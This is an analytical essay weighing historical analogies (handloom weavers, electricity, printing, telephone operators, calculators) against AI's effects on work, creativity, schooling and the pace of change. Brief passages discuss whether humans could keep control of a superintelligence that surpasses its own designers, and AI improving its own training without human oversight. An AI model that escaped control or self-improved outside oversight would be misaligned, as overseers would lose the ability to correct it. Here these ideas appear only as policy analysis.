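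Some workers did far worse than the average. Britain had around a quarter of a million cotton handloom weavers in the 1820s, and their earnings fell by more than half as power looms spread. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, had by then changed his mind about machines. Laye (2026), in *Le Grand Remplacement Numérique*, recalls that Ricardo admitted in 1821 that they could harm workers. In Ricardo's example, an employer with £13,000 to spend on labour sets half his men to building a machine for a year. Afterwards his profit is the same, but he has only £5,500 left to spend on labour, so men who had earned £7,500 are out of work.

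Laye is reviewing a book by the lawyer Arnaud Touati, who warns that AI now threatens managers and office staff. These workers have more savings and political influence than the weavers did, but many also have more pay to lose. Institutions differ too, since most British workers in 1820 could not vote and unions were illegal until 1824. Allen's evidence makes a long lag between output and wages a serious possibility, but given these differences, the length of the lag in Britain is no guide to its length now.

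### Worse jobs instead of fewer

The sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell thinks the argument about disappearing jobs misses the main harm. According to a review of his book in La Vie des idées (2025), he argues that digital technology, and now AI, redefine what workers do and multiply forms of proletarianization, the process by which workers lose their skill and their control over the work. He builds on Antonio Casilli's research into outsourced and fragmented digital labour. His examples include translators, who still have jobs but have less freedom and less room for invention, because they increasingly correct machine translations at the machine's pace.

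Carbonell had already made a similar argument about machine tools in *Le futur du travail*, where he claimed that employers meant to use them to get rid of most machinists and discipline those who stayed. Employers' intentions matter because the same machine can leave a worker with more or less discretion, depending on who programs it.

History partly supports this view. Power looms replaced a skilled trade with closely supervised factory work. But Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found in *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity* (1998) that in the early twentieth century, American industries that used more electricity employed better-educated and better-paid production workers. New technology therefore often degrades work, but not always. Carbonell's claim is also harder to check than a claim about unemployment, because few official statistics measure how much say people have over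 their work.

### Adoption and missing jobs

AI has spread much faster than electric motors did. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that almost 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers had reached about 20% after three years. Firms have been slower to adopt AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 8% of European companies with at least ten employees used it in 2023, and 20% in 2025. These figures count any use at all, so they are more like a count of factories that had bought their first motor than of factories that had rebuilt around motors.

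Forecasts of job losses need the same care. SKEMA Publika's *IA et travail* (2026), from a French business school's think tank, opens with an estimate that AI threatens nearly five million jobs in France by the end of the decade. A committee record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, corrects the way the press used this estimate. The underlying study measured the percentage of tasks that AI could automate, not the number of jobs it would destroy. It also left out the effect on demand, which Cette and Chaney use to explain why earlier fears did not come true. The same record cites a 2023 OECD estimate that 27% of French jobs are at high risk of automation, which also measures exposure to automation rather than job losses.

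US employment data provide more direct evidence. According to Axios, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI only as a possible cause.

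That caution is justified. The decline began five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganized around it. Interest rates had already been rising for a year, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure also depends on extending an old trend line across several unusual years. AI may well explain more of the later part of the gap than of its beginning.

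Payroll records offer some evidence that AI plays a role. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Employers would produce this pattern if they stopped hiring juniors, even without laying anyone off.

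The closest historical match may be the telephone exchange. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied what happened when AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching in American cities between 1920 and 1940, which removed most of the jobs in one of the most common occupations for young women. Later generations of young women were just as likely to find work, some as secretaries and some in lower-paid services. But ten years on, the women already working as operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of the labour force. In the recent American figures, the loss seems to fall on newcomers instead. Some of them may be among the 4.4 million people in new jobs elsewhere, but a count of jobs can't show whether they earn as much as they would have in an office.

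## Whether AI is too different for these comparisons

Printing presses copy texts that someone has already written, and steam engines do work that someone has already planned. AI may differ from both in a relevant way if it can come up with ideas of its own. In *Et l'IA créa*, Doan argues against people who deny that it can and call it frozen knowledge. He agrees that AI models are indisputably statistical algorithms trained on existing data, but he disputes what these people conclude from that. According to the essay's standfirst, the new models can solve mathematical puzzles, write poems and feel "simili-émotions", or imitation emotions, and artists should learn to live with this inventive force.

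The conclusion doesn't follow, because it assumes that a system built from existing material can only reproduce that material. Every mathematical proof follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, yet a new proof adds to what they know. A model that solves an open problem can't have retrieved the solution, because nobody had written it down. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results.

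Poems are weaker evidence. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked ordinary readers to tell poems by ten famous poets from ChatGPT's imitations of those poets. The readers were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. But the model was imitating named poets, so the test measured its skill at imitation. Imitated emotions are barely relevant to the question, since a model could express sadness convincingly in sentences everyone has read before.

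Five days before Doan's essay came out, Imperatrice (2026) reported the opposite view in *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »*. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks current models can't make the intellectual "jump" that a really new idea requires. Famous problems usually stay open because they need a new idea, so the mathematical results since August count against a strict version of Zahavy's claim. But solving a problem that a human posed is different from thinking of the problem, and it is less clear whether models can tell which questions are worth asking.

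### Pastiche and the historian's tools

Doan made a more modest case for AI in January 2025, when he compared image and text models to makers of pastiche and defended the genre. He said pastiche trains writers and helps to identify what makes up a style, a philosophy or a way of seeing the world, and he cited Proust, who wrote many pastiches.

Doan's own examples were mostly images. A few words such as "marble", "British Museum" and "5th century BC" got Midjourney to produce something like a photograph from a museum catalogue. When he asked for a film still with Nero in it, Nero was recognizable, because enough busts and reproductions of them survive. He found this almost moving. The result is also quite close to frozen knowledge, since the likeness depends on what sculptors recorded.

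Proust's case only partly supports the use of a model. In 1908 he retold the story of a fraud about artificial diamonds in the manner of Balzac, Flaubert and others, and he later said he did it to purge himself of the habit of imitation. He benefited because he did the imitating himself, which a writer who asks a model for a page of Flaubert does not do. Doan's other reason is stronger, because even a failed pastiche can be informative. His Napoleon model reproduced the emperor's style but not his thinking, which showed that it is possible to imitate one without the other.

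Doan's expectation that AI will only add to the historian's tools is plausible. Historians check a transcription against a manuscript, and an invented word is a mistake. Artists' work depends on invention, so the same model that helps historians can compete with illustrators. His reassurance is therefore hard to extend from archives to the arts. The 2026 essay's talk of coexistence suggests a less comfortable relationship than a craftsman has with a tool.

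The novelist Frédéric Beigbeder (2025) rejects coexistence. In *France against the robots*, he tells readers to choose between AI and humanity, in a war that allows no neutrality. Morisset (2026), in *La machine qui crée*, is much closer to Doan. He thinks people worry a lot about AI replacing artists and pay too little attention to its new aesthetic effects. He is reviewing *L'Art des IA*, in which the philosopher Jim Gabaret begins by setting aside social and political worries, such as illustrators' fear that AI companies have plundered their past work and will take their future work. Setting these aside is sensible when asking whether AI can make art, but how artists should live with AI depends partly on who gets paid. An illustrator who agrees with Doan that the machine invents has more reason to worry about it.

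### Does a machine that creates still resemble a press or an engine?

Whether AI is too different depends on what someone wants to infer from the comparison. Electricity took a long time to raise productivity largely because factories had to be rebuilt. An AI that can compose original music doesn't help a company reorganize any faster, so this part of the comparison still holds. The reassuring history of employment is a less reliable guide, because each new ability AI gains leaves displaced workers with less work to move into. The printing comparison changes especially for authors. The press took work from copyists and gave authors more readers, but a language model can also do some of the author's work, so authors may now be in the copyists' position.

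The French newsletter barelyhumanai makes a broader form of this objection in *Superintelligence, une révolution industrielle ?*, which criticizes OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposes policies for the approach of superintelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms the smartest people even when they have AI's help. The company compares this change to the arrival of electricity and the combustion engine, and observes that societies built systems to manage the risks of earlier technologies. The newsletter's author replies that those inventions were simple tools that each made one particular thing much easier. The author argues that a safeguard like the seat belt is unlikely to be enough this time, because the new machine would surpass the experts who design its controls.

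The best reply is that people had broken down and mechanized mental work long before AI. The historian Lorraine Daston describes a French example in *Enlightenment Calculations* (1994). In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony needed enormous tables of logarithms, so he organized the calculation like a factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into simple steps, and dozens of workers only added and subtracted. Charles Babbage used this as a model when he set out to build a calculating machine. Electronic computers later replaced offices full of people whose job title was "computer".

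This reply works well for AI that drafts letters or translates contracts, but badly for superintelligence. De Prony's scheme still needed the mathematicians at the top, and no past tool outperformed its makers at nearly everything. Success in regulating cars is therefore very little evidence that people would keep control of a system that did, though this doesn't prove they would lose it.

Neither barelyhumanai nor Makrehchi, a computer scientist whose comparisons come up below, discusses Doan. Filiol and Médiadix discuss him, but they review the Rome book and do not dispute his comparisons for AI. The objections apply most directly to the European financing paper, where Doan and his co-authors use comparisons with coal and electricity to support a forecast.

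### Writing, calculators and learning

Some critics of the industrial comparison prefer an older one. Alombert, in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, places language models in the long history of writing and returns to a story in Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which the god Theuth offers writing to an Egyptian king as a remedy for forgetfulness. The king answers that people who rely on written texts will stop using their memories and repeat things they don't understand. Alombert finds three dangers in the story: weaker memory, a culture that stops renewing itself, and manipulation by sophists, who recite persuasive speeches for money. She thinks all three have returned, with the large difference that writing moved memory outside the mind, whereas a language model also takes over expression.

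She also holds that models systematically eliminate anything new, because they calculate the most probable sequence of words from past data. Doan disputes this view, and it is too strong as a description of the technology. A model generates each word based on everything before it, so the probable continuation of a strange opening can be strange too. Developers also train models by rewarding answers that work, whether or not they resemble existing text.

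Her concern about culture as a whole has better support. In an experiment Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, some writers could get ideas for a short story from GPT-4. Readers judged these writers' stories more creative on average, but the stories were also more alike. Alombert doesn't regard this uniformity as inevitable. She blames the companies that control the technology more than the technology itself, and gives Wikipedia, where contributors debate and correct each other's text, as an example of a better arrangement.

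*(Dés)apprendre avec l'intelligence artificielle générative ?*, an essay on the teaching site of the Gymnase de Nyon, a Swiss upper secondary school, rejects even the comparison with writing. Its author, who signs only as "FF.", objects to the familiar line from writing to printing to the internet to AI. FF. argues that writing and printing changed what people needed to memorize but did not hand learning itself over to an outside technique. If anything, they made pupils less dependent on a teacher's voice. FF. adds that the adults now deciding about AI in schools learned to read, summarize and check facts without it, so their good experience with AI is a poor guide to what will happen to children who start with it.

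FF. cites an experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, who recorded the brain activity of 54 adults as they wrote essays over four months. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and a third used neither. According to FF., 83% of the ChatGPT users couldn't accurately recall what they had written a few minutes earlier, compared with 10% of those who worked unaided. People who began unaided and received ChatGPT in the final session showed unusually high brain activity, which FF. takes to mean that AI helps those who have already done some thinking. But only 18 people took part in that session, and the study included no children.

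There is more evidence on pocket calculators, which did take over a skill that schools teach. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was the fourth grade, when children are about nine or ten, where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. That exception fits FF.'s argument that the order matters. The general result suggests that schools can hand over part of a skill to a machine without pupils losing it. But a calculator can't write a pupil's essay, so the result may not extend to a machine that can do almost all of the homework.

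### Choosing the case that suits the conclusion

An advocate can often reach whatever conclusion he wants by picking the right historical case. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong documented this in *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of how American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam. Officials who thought of Korea expected that American troops could hold the South. George Ball, who thought of the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu, wanted to get out. Both comparisons had some merit, and the facts about Vietnam did not settle which was better.

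The same problem arises with AI. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI to three historical cases. The comparison with nuclear technology suggests that AI could cause irreversible, worldwide harm, so he recommends outside audits and export controls. The Industrial Revolution suggests that productivity will rise after a painful transition, so he calls for retraining and wage insurance. Personal computers, the internet and mobile phones suggest that AI will get cheaper and have many users but only a few dominant producers.

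The three comparisons conflict in at least one place, although Makrehchi regards them as complementary. The nuclear comparison supports keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation, but he uses the computing comparison to recommend investment in open models, which anyone can download. He notes that a model spreads easily once its weights (the numbers that training produces) are public. A government could fund harmless open models and restrict dangerous ones, but someone has to decide which models are dangerous, and neither the nuclear nor the computing case helps much with that decision.

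The choice of historical comparison can also shift responsibility. According to barelyhumanai, comparing AI to electricity lets OpenAI present safety as a task for society rather than for the company that builds the models. This is a fair warning about motives, but a comparison that suits OpenAI can still be accurate.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommended that officials write down how a past case is like the present one and how it differs before drawing any lesson from it. Using several cases, as Makrehchi does, also helps if one looks for what they have in common. Ownership became concentrated in both industrialization and computing, so his expectation that a few companies will control the most advanced AI depends less on the choice of case than his other conclusions do.

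### The transitions that people remember

Makrehchi argues that history contains no true singularities, meaning breaks so sharp that existing laws and institutions stop working, and that every great change eventually became governable. One of his examples is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, which he says evolving states and markets absorbed. But institutions will always appear to have coped in a history written from the winning side. European states did absorb the exchange, but the Aztec and Inca states did not survive it, and disease and conquest killed most of the people of the Americas, perhaps nine in ten.

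Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom describe the general form of this problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Nobody is left to record a catastrophe that kills everyone, so such catastrophes may be more common than the record suggests. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), David Edgerton makes the more everyday complaint that histories of technology dwell on inventions that later succeeded, though most inventions fail. People often compare AI to electricity, for example, but seldom to airships.

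Historians can answer Edgerton by deliberately including failures. In 1954, for example, Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, expected electricity "too cheap to meter", but nuclear power then stalled in many countries because of cost and public opposition. Human extinction is harder to study this way because there are no past cases. The best substitute is probably a near miss, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

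The same selection affects how people judge old visions of the future. For example, in the first part of "L'an deux mille soixante-quinze", an essay whose title echoes Mercier's novel *L'An 2440*, Doan remarks that Boullée's drawings are more futuristic than the novel, in which the narrator falls asleep and wakes in a future Paris. Reletter lists the essay with an image of Boullée's 1784 design for a monument to Isaac Newton, an immense hollow sphere that was never built. Such drawings do look futuristic, but partly because twentieth-century architects came to like bare geometric shapes. Mercier did better on politics, since the Bastille is already gone in his Paris. Neither man foresaw an industrial city. Educated people can evidently live at the start of an enormous change and imagine a quite different one, so AI's effects may be larger or stranger than those now under discussion, but we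 can't tell which from these examples.

### Too few revolutions to count

Even with failures included, few technological changes have been on the scale of steam or electricity, and those few differ from one another in many ways. In 1971 the political scientist Arend Lijphart described this combination of many variables and few cases as the main difficulty of comparative research. If two revolutions raised wages only after a long delay, the delay might be due to the technology, the laws, a war or population growth, and two cases are too few to tell which.

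Researchers can get more cases by asking a narrower question. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how 15 technologies spread through 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. Their study is much better evidence about diffusion than a single story about factories, but it shows when a technology arrived rather than when it changed people's work.

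### Two views of speed in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, two groups published nearly opposite expectations about how quickly AI will change the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of its effects will depend more on how people and organizations change than on what AI can do. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. The group puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

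The two forecasts are about different things, so both could come true. Suppose a building permit takes 30 days, including three for an official to draft the decision. A model that drafts it instantly cuts the wait to 27 days, and even a much more capable model can't cut it further until the office changes its procedure. Doan expects this kind of inertia from public bodies.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI laboratory, but with more favorable numbers. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If 80% of the work goes ten times faster, research that took 100 days takes 28, a gain of about 3.6 times. Even infinitely fast AI could only make it five times faster, because 20 days remain for things like waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips. But a laboratory can reorganize itself without needing a parliament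 to act, and its managers badly want to. If faster research then produces better AI, which speeds up the research again, the gains can compound.

Electricity and steam had loops of this kind too. Steam engines, for example, drained the mines that supplied their coal. But human engineers had to design each improvement, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over that work. The project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Evidence from one laboratory is limited, and the group's forecasts have changed a lot. Previously, even the author who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

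Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. AI research includes both kinds of task. A program can measure whether a change makes a model faster, but choosing a promising line of research takes judgement, which is close to the ability that Zahavy thinks models lack. If models acquire that judgement, less of the work will depend on people, and the AI Futures Project's date will be more plausible.

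Makrehchi proposes tests that could detect both kinds of change. Under these tests, AI breaks with the past if systems materially improve their own training without human oversight, or if it overwhelms labour markets, schools and courts within months. It fits the older pattern if those institutions adapt within years. He treats the tests as signs of a single shift, but their results could differ. For example, AI might transform AI research in 2027 while a town hall still takes 27 days to issue a permit.
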